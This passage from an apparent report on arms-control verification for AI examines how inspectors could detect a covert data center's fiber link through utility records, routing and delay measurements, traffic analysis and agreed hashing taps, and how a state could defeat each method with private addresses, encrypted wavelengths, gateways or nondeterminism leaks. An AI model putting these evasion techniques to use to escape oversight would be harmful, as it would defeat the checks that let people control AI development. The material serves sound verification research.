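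The story relies mainly on what one man remembered nine years later, and no agency confirmed it. Data Center Knowledge's *Some Fiber is Darker Than Others* (2009) repeats the *Post*'s account without adding a witness. But the story is consistent with what other people in the area told Gardner. An engineer who was moving utility lines for a new railway said someone had warned his project team about such visits, and a former county official recalled that unmapped lines had once delayed a road expansion.

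If Georgelas was right, the maps available to builders omitted a government cable in a country with unusually open records. AT&T must still have had a splice record or something like it, because its crew could find and join the right strands within hours. Whoever sent the men in suits also knew quickly where the damage was. Bicknell had no doubt that such people read the feed of excavation notices, which would let them watch over a cable without marking it for anyone else.

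The reaction to the cut was more revealing than the cable, because unmapped cables are not unusual. Crews on the railway project at Tysons hit about three dozen lines, although engineers had studied land records and maps and dug more than 600 test holes. Some ordinary commercial lines weren't on the utility maps either. An analyst who finds an unmapped cable therefore has little reason to think it is secret unless the owner behaves strangely when someone damages it.

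Accidents like this depend on how much digging goes on nearby. Spread Networks put up white poles with orange tops every few hundred yards to warn people about its cable. A state that left out the poles would hide the line better but make a cut more likely, at least in a busy suburb. In empty farmland, an unmarked cable might lie undisturbed for decades. Even if someone cut it, a foreign analyst might never hear about it, or might hear too late to make use of the news, as the *Post* reported the Tysons accident nine years after it happened.

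### Where the state owns the carriers

Durairajan and colleagues believed that anyone could repeat their work in other countries with similar source materials, but China mostly lacks them. The state controls the three main carriers, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom. It also owns the land in cities, and village collectives own most of the rest, so a carrier has few private landowners to negotiate with or face in court. Negotiations and lawsuits with such landowners produced many of the documents behind the American map.

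Publicly available Chinese sources can reveal a lot about data centers. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and the American research group SCSP, identified 207 Chinese-owned AI data centers, 106 of them already operating. Where possible, it recorded each one's address, computing capacity and main companies involved. Of the 856 organizations it connected with the building program, at least 88 had documented ties to the military, the defense industry or groups under US sanctions. But it counted only publicly announced data centers, so we can't infer from it whether these sources would reveal sites that the government wants to hide.

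Several kinds of Chinese documents might mention a fiber link:

- Carriers' tenders for cable: China Mobile buys cable in bulk and publishes the totals. In 2023 it asked for bids on roughly 100 million fiber-kilometers. A 40 km spur with 144 fibers uses 5,760, or less than 0.01% of that, and could come out of ordinary stock.
- Tenders for construction and leased lines: provincial branches of the carriers advertise construction work, sometimes with the county or route. Schools, hospitals and government offices advertise for leased lines, often with the bandwidth and the addresses.
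- Company filings: listed makers of cable and transmission equipment report their total sales and largest contracts. A petabit network across several provinces might show up there, but a single spur would not.
- Contractors' advertising: Hoch lists its work for Spread Networks as a sample of what it can do. A Chinese builder might do the same if nobody had told it that the job was sensitive.

Chinese law lets agencies skip public tenders for projects that involve state secrets, so a covert link would probably never appear in the tenders. The other sources reveal a link only if someone makes a mistake, and a careful government can make mistakes less likely by giving the work to a military construction unit. China has also restricted foreign access to some of its company databases in recent years. An analyst will probably find no record of a small link that the state has hidden, so a lack of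 records doesn't show whether one exists.

There may be no lease to find. A ministry could tell a carrier to set aside a few strands, or use fiber that belongs to the military or the state power company. No customer would then sign a contract or pay a commercial price, and no outside lawyer or lender would see any paperwork.

Public documents on railways, power lines and carriers' advertised routes would still show roughly where long-haul fiber already exists. An analyst who suspects a building can use them to work out the shortest likely path for a spur and order images of that strip. If the building stands next to a major route, the spur may be so short that there is almost nothing to photograph.

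The carrier or military unit that maintains the cable would have the most useful records, since repair crews need a splice record even for a secret line. An intelligence agency might get that record from a technician or by breaking into the carrier's computers. The entry might contain only a circuit number and a false customer name, but the strands would still have to lead to the right building.

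## Detecting a new link by routing and delay measurements

An analyst who can't get a carrier's records can still test part of its network from abroad. Network operators tell each other which routes they offer, and outsiders can read many of these announcements. Anyone can also send a signal to a computer that answers and time the reply. Both methods have revealed that a country was using a new cable when its government had not yet said so.

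### How networks announce routes

The internet consists of about 75,000 separately run networks, which belong to carriers, universities, companies and governments. They find routes to each other through the Border Gateway Protocol, or BGP:

1. A network announces to its neighbors which blocks of internet addresses it can deliver data to.
2. Each neighbor picks the best route it has heard for a block, adds its own number to the path, and passes the route on to some or all of its other neighbors.
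3. A distant router ends up with a path for each block, which lists the networks the data will cross.

Two networks that appear next to each other in a path have a working connection. If nobody has seen that pair before, the networks may have started using a new cable or signed a new contract for an existing one.

Two public projects, RIPE RIS and RouteViews, record the routes that volunteers' routers receive. *The Next Generation of BGP Data Collection Platforms* (Alfroy, Holterbach and colleagues, 2024) found that only 1.1% of networks host a recording point. Links to a paid provider are fairly easy to see because the provider announces its customers' addresses widely, but two networks that exchange traffic as equals usually announce the link only to their own customers. In the paper's simulations of smaller internets, recording points in 1% of networks revealed a median of 16% of these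 links between equals.

Routers also pass on only their best route, so a backup link may stay invisible until the main one fails. Alfroy and colleagues found 192,000 links in a private collector's records that the public projects lacked, and 401,000 in the public records that the private collector lacked. A newer platform is meant to fill the gaps. According to APNIC's *bgproutes.io* (2026), its goal is the widest possible view, while the older projects prioritize keeping old data. In a 2025 talk about the platform, Holterbach, Alfroy and Pelsser said the older projects' share of networks had stayed flat for two decades.

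### What a round trip can prove

The simplest delay measurement is a ping, which sends a small packet of data to a computer and times the reply. A traceroute sends a series of packets that expire after one router, two routers and so on. The router where a packet expires normally sends back a notice, so the sender gets a list of the routers along the path and a round-trip time for each.

Light takes 5 microseconds to travel through a kilometer of fiber, so a round trip of one millisecond means that the computer is at most 100 km away by cable. In *Unintended consequences*, Fanou, Huffaker and colleagues calculated that a round trip through a 6,165 km cable between Brazil and Angola would take at least 62 milliseconds. They then identified the routers at the two ends of the cable by looking in traceroutes for a jump in delay of about that size between neighboring routers.

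A short delay is much better evidence than a long one. Nothing can make light in fiber go faster, but a busy router or a roundabout path can easily add 50 milliseconds. Replies may also return by a different route, perhaps through another cable, as Weaver explains in *Increasing the Resolution of Submarine Cable Network Performance*. Analysts therefore repeat a measurement many times and give the most weight to the shortest delay.

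A signal takes about 240 milliseconds to travel up to a geostationary satellite, about 36,000 km above the equator, and back down. If the reply also goes by geostationary satellite, the round trip takes at least about 480 milliseconds. A shorter round trip means that at least one direction used another kind of link. Before about 2020, that link was nearly always a cable, but satellites such as Starlink's now orbit only a few hundred kilometers up and add far less delay.

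### The Cuban cable

ALBA-1, a 1,600 km cable between Venezuela and Cuba, reached the Cuban coast in February 2011. It was due to enter service that July, but Cuba's internet traffic kept going through satellites and the government didn't explain why. Doug Madory, an analyst at the internet monitoring company Renesys, set his tools to detect any new connection into the country.

On January 14, 2013, the routing data showed the Spanish carrier Telefonica providing service to ETECSA, Cuba's state carrier. Renesys was also timing round trips to Cuba from four cities in the United States, Mexico and Brazil, according to the Associated Press's *Cuba using undersea fiber-optic cable* (2013). The trade publication Capacity reported the successive readings:

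| Round trip | First seen | What it implied |
|---|---|---|
| Above 480 ms | Before January 14 | Satellite in both directions |
| 400 to 480 ms | Week of January 14 | Cable in at least one direction |
| 180 to 220 ms | January 22 | Cable in both directions |

In his original report, reprinted as Fierce Network's *Cuba's subsea cable goes live*, Madory concluded from the middle reading that data was probably entering Cuba through the cable and leaving by satellite. He suspected that ETECSA had either planned this or misconfigured its routers. The last reading ruled out a satellite link in either direction, because even one satellite crossing takes longer than 220 milliseconds.

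ETECSA confirmed the discovery on January 24, four days after Madory published it. AFP's *Cuba turns on fiber-optic IT link to Venezuela* (2013) quotes ETECSA's statement that tests with real internet traffic had begun on January 10. Outside measurement had therefore detected the new service within about four days of the start of those tests. But ETECSA also said the cable had been working since August 2012, at first carrying international telephone calls, and Madory's tools had not detected it during those five months.

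The readings showed that Cuba was using a cable, but not how much data it could carry, since a short message arrives about as quickly over a small link as over a large one. They didn't show the exact path either. The cable accounts for only about 16 milliseconds of a round trip, and Madory had expected round trips of less than 50 milliseconds from nearby countries.

Traceroutes from both ends can show more. In 2015, *In and Out of Cuba*, by Bischof, Rula and Bustamante, reported traceroutes from a device in Havana and from others abroad. On a trace from Miami, the round trip took 537 milliseconds to a satellite provider's station in Cuba but only 308 to the next network. The farther network's replies arrived sooner because they returned through the cable, while the station's went back by satellite. Data was now entering Cuba by satellite and leaving by cable, the reverse of the arrangement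 Madory had found.

If a verifier published its evidence of a new link, a state with a covert site would read it and might fix the mistake that had exposed the site. Madory (2023), in *Cuba and the Geopolitics of Submarine Cables*, recalls meeting ETECSA's director a few months after he posted his findings. The director admitted that his engineers had fixed the one-way routing after reading the post.

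The same method has detected new links elsewhere. 38 North's *Russia Provides New Internet Connection to North Korea* (2017) reports that a route through the Russian carrier TransTeleCom appeared in North Korea on October 1, 2017. Until then, the country's only connection had run through China Unicom. In *Ending Saint Helena's Exile from the Internet* (2023), Madory described detecting the remote island's first submarine cable within hours. All three places had very few outside connections, so a new one stood out. A new link inside a large country would be harder to notice among thousands of others, even if it carried public traffic.

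### Timing trades between Chicago and New Jersey

Outsiders can also learn about a link from what its users do. In *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York*, Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest (2013) used trade records from both areas and found that the time news took to travel one way between their markets fell by about 3 milliseconds from April 2010 to August 2012. They did this without sending any packets over the links.

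Chicago's exchange sells futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Exchanges in New Jersey sell shares in a fund, known as SPY, that follows the same index. When the futures price moves, trading programs in New Jersey react as soon as the news reaches them. The study measured the interval in three steps:

1. For each of 558 trading days, it listed every millisecond in which a trade changed the futures price. Increases alone happened about 10,000 times a day.
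2. It counted the orders for the fund that traders added or removed in New Jersey during the 30 milliseconds before and after each change.
3. It averaged the results. A single reaction could be a coincidence, but the average over thousands of price changes rose sharply once the news had had time to arrive.

The comparison worked because both exchanges set their clocks by GPS. Measuring one-way delay requires the clocks at both ends to agree, unlike measuring a round trip, which uses only one clock.

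In April 2010, markets in New Jersey could react to a change in Chicago after 7.25 to 7.95 milliseconds over the fastest fiber route. Spread Networks' private line, which opened that August, cut this to about 6.65 milliseconds. The new fiber therefore accounts for 0.6 to 1.3 milliseconds of the fall in reaction time. Most of the rest came from microwave networks, which traders began using around March 2011. Microwaves travel through air about 50% faster than light travels through glass, and would take 3.93 milliseconds along the straightest possible path.

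From the trades alone, an analyst would have known that news was traveling faster but not what was carrying it. Spread Networks had announced the fiber line, and Laughlin and colleagues reconstructed 15 microwave routes from public radio licenses. An analyst could also learn almost nothing about capacity from the timing. By the study's estimate, the price changes that triggered trades in the fund amounted to about one bit per second.

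Some of the speedup may not have come from faster links. A few New Jersey trades came less than 3.93 milliseconds after the price changes in Chicago, too soon for any signal from Chicago to have arrived. Either trading programs were predicting the price changes, or firms were placing orders in both markets at agreed times. If sites could coordinate in advance like this, an analyst could mistake it for a link.

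### Why a private link escapes both methods

In each case, outsiders could observe activity at the ends of the link. Telefonica announced ETECSA's addresses to the rest of the internet, and the traders' orders left time-stamped records that anyone could buy. Outside measurement can detect a link that carries public routes or whose users act publicly soon after a message crosses it.

A covert site on a private link normally meets neither condition. Two buildings that share a leased fiber pair can use private address ranges, which nobody announces on the public internet. Any BGP announcements between the sites stay inside their own network. An outsider's ping has no route to either building, and the routers can ignore any ping that does arrive.

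A lit service isn't much easier to detect. A carrier can give the customer a separate wavelength or carry its data inside a tunnel, so that the customer's routers never appear in a traceroute. Fanou and colleagues say the ends of a cable are harder to identify when operators use it this way. Their method also assumes the analyst already knows which cable to study, roughly when it opened and which network runs it.

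The trading method also lacks the data it needs. Sites that train a model together exchange updates thousands of times, but no public record shows when one site sent an update or when another acted on it.

A search that finds nothing is therefore very weak evidence that a site has no link. In May 2012 Venezuela's science minister said ALBA-1 was "absolutely operational", and a former ETECSA official said only government bodies could use it, according to the Miami Herald's *Fiber-optic cable benefiting only Cuban government*. A Renesys official said there was no evidence that Cuba was using the cable. All three statements could be true, because government traffic on a private connection would not have appeared in Renesys's data. North Korea's link to Russia may have gone undetected for longer. TransTeleCom told 38 North that it had "historically had a connection" under an agreement signed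 in 2009, eight years before the route appeared.

Unchanged or longer delays don't rule out a new public link. After the Brazil–Angola cable opened, the median round-trip time doubled on paths from elsewhere in Africa to Angola that used it, because some data now crossed to South America and back.

Suppose an analyst thinks a building has a 50% chance of having a private link, and that these methods would detect one such link in 50. Finding nothing should lower the analyst's estimate only from 50% to 49.5%.

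### Mistakes and uses that could expose a site

The most likely mistake is giving some of the site's equipment public addresses, perhaps so that engineers can reach it from home. If the site gets its own block of addresses, a new route may appear in public routing records. If the addresses come from a block the carrier already announces, no new route appears, but a traceroute may still find the equipment. The research group CAIDA regularly sends traceroutes to a random address in every announced block of 256 addresses. Its archives go back years, so an analyst who later learned one of the site's addresses could search them for old traceroutes in which it appears.

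Router names can reveal more about a router's location than addresses do, because carriers often include an abbreviation of the city to help their own engineers. Fanou and colleagues used the names of neighboring routers to place the ends of the Angolan cable in Sangano and Fortaleza.

Without such a name, delay gives only a rough location. If a computer in a nearby city gets a reply from the site in 0.9 milliseconds, the site is within 90 km of that city, an area of about 25,000 square kilometers. Measurements from other cities would narrow this area, but not to a single building. Delay is more useful for ruling out a suspected building. If a reply from an address arrives sooner than light could travel to the building and back, the address must be somewhere else.

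Collecting web pages directly from the site would be riskier than leaving a public address idle, because every website visited could record the site's address and the time. If 10,000 simultaneous attempts at a reinforcement learning task each opened a page every ten seconds, they would make about 86 million requests a day. Companies that protect many websites from attack would probably notice. The state could instead send the requests through a gateway, an ordinary data center that forwards them, so that the websites would record only the gateway's address.

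Serving users creates the most public activity, but a gateway can hide the site's location in this case too. *AI Greenferencing* (2025) proposes running models beside wind farms and routing users' requests through existing Microsoft data centers. Many of the farms are within a 20-millisecond round trip of such a data center, which would add only 1 to 8% to the wait for the first word of a reply. A covert site could use the same arrangement from up to 2,000 km away. A user who pinged the service would measure only the distance to the gateway.

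The model's response time is no better a guide. *WANSpec* (2026) describes measurements of models in several regions of Amazon's cloud, where waiting for a free chip could affect response time more than distance. A data center on another continent could sometimes reply sooner than a busy one nearby. An analyst looking for 20 milliseconds of extra travel time would have to separate it from waiting times that can change by far more from one minute to the next.

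## What encrypted traffic on a link reveals

Public route and delay measurements can't cover a private link, so a verifier has to observe the link directly to learn what it carries. A carrier could copy the traffic on a lit service and hand it over. An intelligence agency could secretly attach a network tap to copy the signal. At a declared site, the state could let the verifier install a tap openly.

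The operator of a covert site would almost certainly encrypt its data, so a carrier or an intelligence agency couldn't read it. Either could still do traffic analysis, which means drawing conclusions from the endpoints, volume, direction and timing of communications.

### What each layer of encryption leaves visible

Computers send data in packets. Each packet has a header, which holds addresses and other delivery information, and a payload, which holds the contents. Any device that forwards a packet has to read at least part of the header, so what an observer can see depends on which equipment encrypts the packet.

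| Where the encryption happens | Common method | What an observer can still see |
|---|---|---|
| In the server that sends the data | TLS, which also protects web pages | Addresses of both servers, and the size, time and direction of each packet |
| In a gateway at the edge of the site | IPsec tunnel | Addresses of the two gateways, and the size, time and direction of each packet |
| In the network devices at the two ends of a link | MACsec | Hardware addresses of the two devices, and the size, time and direction of each packet |
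| In the optical transmitter | Encrypted wavelength | That the wavelength is on, and how fast it runs |

Traffic reveals the least when it is encrypted at the wavelength level. The transmitter sends bits at a constant rate and fills the gaps between packets with padding, which looks the same as data after encryption. An observer therefore can't tell whether an 800 Gbps wavelength is full or empty. A constant flow of filler traffic removes the timing clues at any layer.

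Splice records can show which buildings a private fiber joins, so the cable is often better evidence of the endpoints than the addresses in its traffic. The addresses can add detail about what is inside a building when the servers encrypt their own traffic, because an observer can then count how many servers use the link. But if a gateway encrypts everything for the site, the observer sees the same two gateways whether the building holds 100 chips or 100,000.

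Looking for a pattern in the traffic takes very little storage. Recording a day of traffic at 3.2 Tbps would take about 35 PB, but counting only the bytes that pass in each direction every tenth of a second would produce about 14 MB a day. Receiving the signal is harder, since a tap needs a separate receiver for each wavelength.

### The interception of Google's and Yahoo's private links

Intelligence agencies have tapped private links between data centers before. In October 2013 the *Washington Post* described MUSCULAR, a project run by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart, GCHQ. The report relied on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NSA reportedly collecting data secretly from Google, Yahoo* (2013), the documents say that the agencies collected data from Google and Yahoo, including complete copies of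 Yahoo email accounts, as it crossed fiber lines between the companies' buildings. The article notes that the documents don't say the agencies entered any data center.

One of the documents, dated January 2013, reported more than 181 million new records in the previous 30 days. The records included content, such as text, audio and video, and metadata about who had communicated with whom. The NSA denied collecting vast quantities of Americans' data this way, and US officials would neither confirm nor deny the interception.

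Democracy Now!'s *NSA Secretly Breaking Into Google, Yahoo Data Links* (2013) quotes Google's chief lawyer objecting to the interception of data from "our private fiber networks". Keeping traffic off the public internet had not protected it. The case is weaker evidence that an agency could reach a link inside a hostile country, because the agencies worked outside the United States, from what the *Post* called "undisclosed interception points" (reprinted in Statewatch's *NSA infiltrates links to Yahoo, Google data centers worldwide, Snowden documents say*). If a covert site's link never leaves the country, an agency might have to send someone to the cable, as the CIA did near Moscow.

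The agencies could read so much because the companies did not yet encrypt all the traffic between their data centers. Google was already adding encryption when the story appeared. Google (2017) later described a system that automatically encrypts any traffic leaving the physical boundaries Google controls, including traffic between data centers. By 2025 Google was using the PSP protocol within and between its data centers, according to Google Cloud's *Encryption in transit*. PSP gives each connection its own key. It can run on the servers' network cards, which leaves little encryption work for the main processors.

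A tap on the same fibers today would yield far less readable content, but encryption by the servers still leaves addresses, sizes and times exposed. A verifier should expect at most that from a covert site, and possibly less if the operator also encrypts the link.

### What each activity should look like

The examples below use the same 2-trillion-parameter model as before, with ten-second steps. They assume that the observer can see packet sizes and times and that the link carries no other traffic.

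| Activity | Main direction | Expected pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Loading training data | In | One transfer lasting hours or days, then very little |
| Synchronous training | Both ways, equally | About 4 TB each way at every step |
| Low-communication training, whole model at once | Both ways, equally | 1 to 4 TB each way every 500 steps, or about 83 minutes |
| Low-communication training, one of 24 fragments at each step, as in Decoupled DiLoCo | Both ways, equally | About 42 GB each way at every step at 4 bits per parameter, so the whole model (1 TB) takes 24 steps, or 4 minutes |
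| Generating attempts for reinforcement learning | Mostly in | A 1 TB copy of the weights every ten minutes to an hour, with a steady flow of text going out |
| Serving users | Both ways, unequally | Irregular requests and replies, with more traffic when users are awake |

The most distinctive feature of joint training is probably the constant size of the exchanges. The number of parameters normally stays fixed during a run, so each site sends the same amount of data every time and receives about as much as it sends. A four-week synchronous run with ten-second steps would contain about 240,000 nearly identical exchanges.

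The size of an exchange also gives a rough idea of the size of the model. An exchange of 4 TB in each direction implies 2 trillion parameters if the sites use 16 bits for each one, or 8 trillion if they compress each to 4 bits.

These bursts stand out only if the sites send their updates quickly and then stop. Sites that exchange data while calculating would spread each transfer over most of the available time. Sending 1 TB over 83 minutes requires only 1.6 Gbps, which could be hard to notice on a busy 100 Gbps link.

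Kryś, Sharma and Egan discuss a similar problem in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), in which a developer splits a run among several cloud companies to stay below a legal limit. They think an investigator might detect this from how much data each group of chips exchanges and with which internet addresses. But the companies would have to share that information, and the developer could probably disguise the pattern. The participants in INTELLECT-1 exchanged results only every 38 minutes, and Kryś and colleagues note that the participants could have lengthened this interval by several steps.

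*Beyond Training* (2026) goes further and describes each site's bandwidth use in low-communication training as "indistinguishable from non-AI workloads". It cites earlier work for this and reports no measurements. The claim is plausible for the volume of traffic, since many businesses use a few gigabits per second, but less convincing for the pattern, because few businesses repeatedly send the same amount of data in both directions for weeks.

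### Backups and replication can look similar

Ordinary data centers also send each other large amounts of data on a regular schedule. For example, a company may back up its files to another city every night. That traffic runs mostly one way, and the amount depends on how much changed during the day. But if two data centers back each other up, large transfers run in both directions.

Database replication keeps a second copy of a database up to date. Many systems send each change as it happens, so traffic rises and falls with customer activity, and only short confirmations come back. Other systems collect changes and send them every 15 minutes or every hour. These scheduled transfers are the most likely to resemble low-communication training, especially if two sites copy to each other.

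An analyst could tell a training run from a company's routine database copying by checking whether the size of the transfers varies. A retailer's database changes more on a busy afternoon than at four in the morning, so its transfers are larger then, while a training run exchanges the same amount at both times. The analyst would need to observe the link for several days, including a weekend. At one exchange every 83 minutes, a week would provide about 120 exchanges to compare. Even then, a company that copied a complete archive of fixed size on a schedule could cause a false alarm.

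Sending weights out for reinforcement learning can look like the traffic of a video company, which also sends large files from one place to many others on a schedule, so that films are stored near its viewers. An analyst might be able to tell the two apart by file size, because every copy of the weights is the same size, while film files vary with the length of the film.

Traffic from serving a model resembles ordinary web traffic because both rise and fall with users' daily activity, but the size and timing of the packets may differ. A web server usually sends a page as a rapid series of full packets of about 1,500 bytes. A chatbot that sends each token as soon as the model produces it sends many small packets over a longer period. The operator would remove this clue by sending replies in larger pieces.

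### Studies that recognize AI work from traffic

Researchers have identified several kinds of machine-learning work without reading the data. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) sorted the chips in a large cluster into separate training jobs. In federated learning, several devices train copies of a model on their own data and send the changes to a server. *FLARE* (Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an observer could tell which kind of model each device was training. *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning* (Shuvo and Hossain, 2025) was an earlier, smaller test of the same question. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) identified which language model had produced a reply.

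| Study | Setting | Accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Switches inside a cluster of 2,880 chips | Found all 19 training jobs | No rate given |
| Shuvo and colleagues | Wi-Fi network with a server and three small computers | Combined score of at least 98% with familiar models, 88 to 91% with unfamiliar ones added | About 15% of alarms for image models, once unfamiliar models were added |
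| Shuvo and Hossain | One PC acting as both server and clients | 96 to 100% on 23 recordings | At most one mistake of any kind |
| Pouryousef and colleagues | The user's end of a connection to a language model | 97.7% in choosing among ten known models | No other kinds of traffic in the test |

None of these teams tested its method on a long-haul link, and none had to distinguish AI training from backups or database replication, as a verifier would.

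Jiang and colleagues studied the most realistic training jobs but had far more information than a tap on a link would provide. Their software looked at one minute of traffic records and grouped the chips that had exchanged data, since chips in different jobs don't communicate. It then used a plan of the cluster to merge groups that shared servers. On a link between two gateways, there might be only one pair of addresses to group. The software also didn't need to detect whether a group was training a model, because customers rented the whole platform for training.

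Their method of timing training steps may be more useful to a verifier. Each step ended with a burst of traffic as the chips combined their gradients. The software used the gaps between transfers to work out when each step began and ended, with an error below 0.3% on a job with 1,024 chips. Synchronous training across two sites should produce a similar rhythm on the link between them, at least if the sites pause to exchange data.

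Federated learning resembles low-communication training more closely, since each device works alone between exchanges. Shuvo and colleagues found that recordings of roughly four to seven minutes worked best. Longer ones included idle periods and several rounds of training, which blurred the pattern. An analyst watching a covert link would have a similar problem choosing how long to record, and wouldn't know in advance whether the exchanges came every ten seconds or every hour.

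When the test included unfamiliar models, the classifier still recognized all the image models, but it also mistook some of the new models for image models. It never mistook a new model for one that processes sequences, such as sensor readings, but it missed about a fifth of the sequence models. All the unfamiliar traffic came from other models, so the test did not measure how often the classifier would mistake a backup for a model's traffic.

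The earlier test by Shuvo and Hossain deserves little weight. It used 16 recordings to train the classifiers and 23 to test them, so the reported accuracy of 95.7% means they misclassified one recording.

Pouryousef and colleagues collected much more data, sending each of 60 prompts 100 times to each of ten models, or 60,000 exchanges in all. Using only the size, timing and direction of the packets, they could guess which of six categories a prompt belonged to, such as writing code or summarizing, with 76.7% accuracy. But the models were small, the team had separated each exchange from all others, and every exchange came from one of ten models known in advance. Someone tapping a covert site's link might see thousands of conversations mixed together in one tunnel, from a model nobody outside had ever used.

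An observer who can't see individual packets would do worse. *FLINT* (2026), another study of federated learning, looked at the radio signals of a 5G network instead of its packets and found that coarse traffic statistics were not enough to distinguish modern families of models.

Work on other kinds of encrypted traffic gives further reason for caution. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (Pekár, Plný and Hynek, 2026) explains that classifiers can sort encrypted traffic using statistics such as packet sizes and times, but that mistakes in measurement and testing are common. *SoK* (Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that most proposed classifiers for encrypted traffic had mistakenly used unencrypted traffic because their developers relied on old datasets.

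A verifier could fill part of this gap fairly cheaply. Companies already train models across two data centers, so a verifier could arrange to record the traffic on such a link during training, nightly backups and database replication, then measure how often a classifier confuses the three. Until someone does this, an analyst who sees regular bursts of equal size has good reason to suspect training, but no measured error rate for that inference.

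### Agreed taps at declared sites

A tap that both sides agree to can get around encryption, because the operator has to explain the traffic later. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose such a tap in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. It would fingerprint everything entering or leaving a declared cluster. Each fingerprint is a hash, a short string of numbers calculated from the data. Changing any part of the data changes its hash, and nobody can reconstruct the data by running the calculation backward.

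The system would work as follows:

1. Inspectors make sure that every outside connection passes through the tap.
2. Incoming traffic reaches a gateway, which removes the encryption used on the outside network, and then enters the tap. If the operator also encrypts traffic inside the building, the tap fingerprints the encrypted version and the operator keeps the keys.
3. The tap overwrites parts of the packet headers that could carry hidden messages. It uses random numbers to which both sides contribute, so neither side can choose them.
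4. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the operator can't send a code through the gaps between them.
5. It calculates hashes of the payloads and sends only the hashes to the verifier. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of this signal to check that nothing else is leaving.
6. The operator stores the original data. When the verifier later picks a hash, the operator has to enter the matching data into a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks that it produces the same hash.

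The verifier never sees the data itself. After enough successful checks, it can be fairly confident that the chips were too busy with declared work to do much else.

A verifier could still recover very short messages by guessing their contents, hashing each guess, and comparing the hashes. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialized chip could guess any sensible sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message, or computing each hash over many packets.

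#### What the taps would cost

Cankaya separately estimates that taps on the outside links would add less than 0.01% to a data center's upfront cost. Taps on the much faster links inside would add about 0.2 to 1.5%, and would probably have to sample the traffic instead of capturing all of it.

Storing the data costs more than tapping it. Cankaya and colleagues assume that a cluster of 100,000 chips produces 200 million tokens per second and sends each one separately in about 200 bytes. The operator would then have to store 1,260 PB a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million. They estimate that this is less than 1% of the cost of the data center, and grouping tokens or compressing the data would make storage considerably cheaper.

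That estimate covers a site that serves users. A declared site that lawfully trained a model jointly with another site, sending data at 3.2 Tbps, would send ten times as much. The drives to store a year of this traffic would cost about €225 million at the same price, unless the operator could reliably recompute the exchanges instead of storing them.

#### What they assume

The most important assumption is that the operator has no other way to communicate with the cluster. An unnoticed fiber or a hidden radio would defeat the system, and the proposal relies on physical inspectors to find one.

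The facility must also be able to repeat the computations exactly. Running the same model twice on the same input can produce slightly different results, and the operator could hide data in those differences. In the worst case, a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 Mbps this way, enough to send out a 1 TB model in under three days. Cankaya and colleagues think that newer software, which gives identical results every time, could bring the leak rate close to zero.

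Nobody has built the complete device yet. The team's software simulation handled about 39 Mbps, far below the 320 Gbps or so that the cluster in their example would send out. Other engineers have built equipment that cleans packet headers at 100 Gbps, so speed is probably a smaller obstacle than keeping the whole building sealed.

### When a declared site exposes a covert partner

The proposal could expose a covert site that works with a declared one, although it isn't designed to find undeclared chips. Suppose the two sites train the 2-trillion-parameter model together and exchange 1 TB in each direction every 83 minutes. If the exchange passes through the tap, the verifier receives hashes of data that the declared operator can't match to any permitted work. Inspectors could then ask where the data went and follow the fiber toward the covert site.

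The operator might try to run a separate cable around the tap, but inspectors would only need to search one known building and its entrance conduits.

Hiding the exchange inside permitted traffic would be too slow for this kind of training. At 40 Mbps, sending 1 TB takes about 56 hours instead of 83 minutes. Reinforcement learning would be harder to rule out, because a site that generates attempts sends out mostly text, and the proposed tap does not limit how much hidden data can come in. The verifier would also need to check that the declared site's chips were not doing extra work.

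The tap could also make it risky to serve the finished model from a declared data center, because the operator could not use its declared model to reproduce the answers that users received from the forbidden one.

If two covert sites were linked to each other, neither would have an agreed tap or an operator who must account for its traffic. A verifier would have to find the link and tap it secretly, and would then probably see only encrypted packets or a wavelength running at a constant rate.

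Working taps at declared sites would still make a large violation harder, because a state that wanted 100,000 H100s for a forbidden run would have to hide nearly all of them. Without the taps, it could hide 20,000 and borrow the rest from declared data centers.

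## Weighing a suspicious link as evidence

Even a secret tap may reveal very little, so an analyst will often have to judge a building by whether it has a link and by other signs around it. How strong the link is as evidence depends on its base rate, which is how common such links are at buildings unrelated to secret AI training.

### Ordinary places that get new fiber

Most new high-capacity fiber leads to places like these:

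| Place | Why it needs the fiber | What else it may share with a covert site |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier exchange | It joins the cables of many networks | Few windows, few staff, cooling, constant power use |
| Commercial data center | Its customers send and receive data | Nearly everything |
| Military base | Command systems, radar, drone video | Fences, secrecy, no public permits |
| University or laboratory | Researchers move large datasets | Sometimes a small AI cluster |
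| Mine | Remotely controlled machines, cameras | A remote location, digging, heavy power use |

Mines are particularly hard for an analyst to assess. Teague and colleagues note that a state could hide an underground data center in a mine, power it off-grid, and pass off the construction as mining or civil works. Scher and Thiergart add that some methods of detecting underground construction may not distinguish a data center from anything else underground. A real mine would therefore look much the same from outside as one that hides a data center.

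A remote location doesn't make a cable suspicious. China's plan for its communications industry to 2030, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026), calls for extending gigabit networks to villages, including some with as few as 20 households, and to outlying work sites.

### How fast the base rate is growing

AI companies are paying for a lot of new fiber. *Zayo locks in fiber supply as AI infrastructure demand intensifies* (Tomás, 2026) reports that the American carrier Zayo plans to add 15,000 route miles (24,000 km) by 2030. More than 8,000 of those miles are long-haul fiber that Zayo is building with Nvidia.

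By Zayo's own breakdown, only 3,000 of the 8,000 "new" miles are on new routes, of which there are six. The rest, more than 5,000 miles, are overbuilds, which add fiber along routes it already has. The 15,000-mile total also includes both types. Still, the original plan in January 2025 was for only 5,000 miles. The finance chief of Lumen, another carrier, said new long-haul routes don't have a good business model, according to Fierce Network's *Zayo confirms Nvidia as its new ‘monster' customer*.

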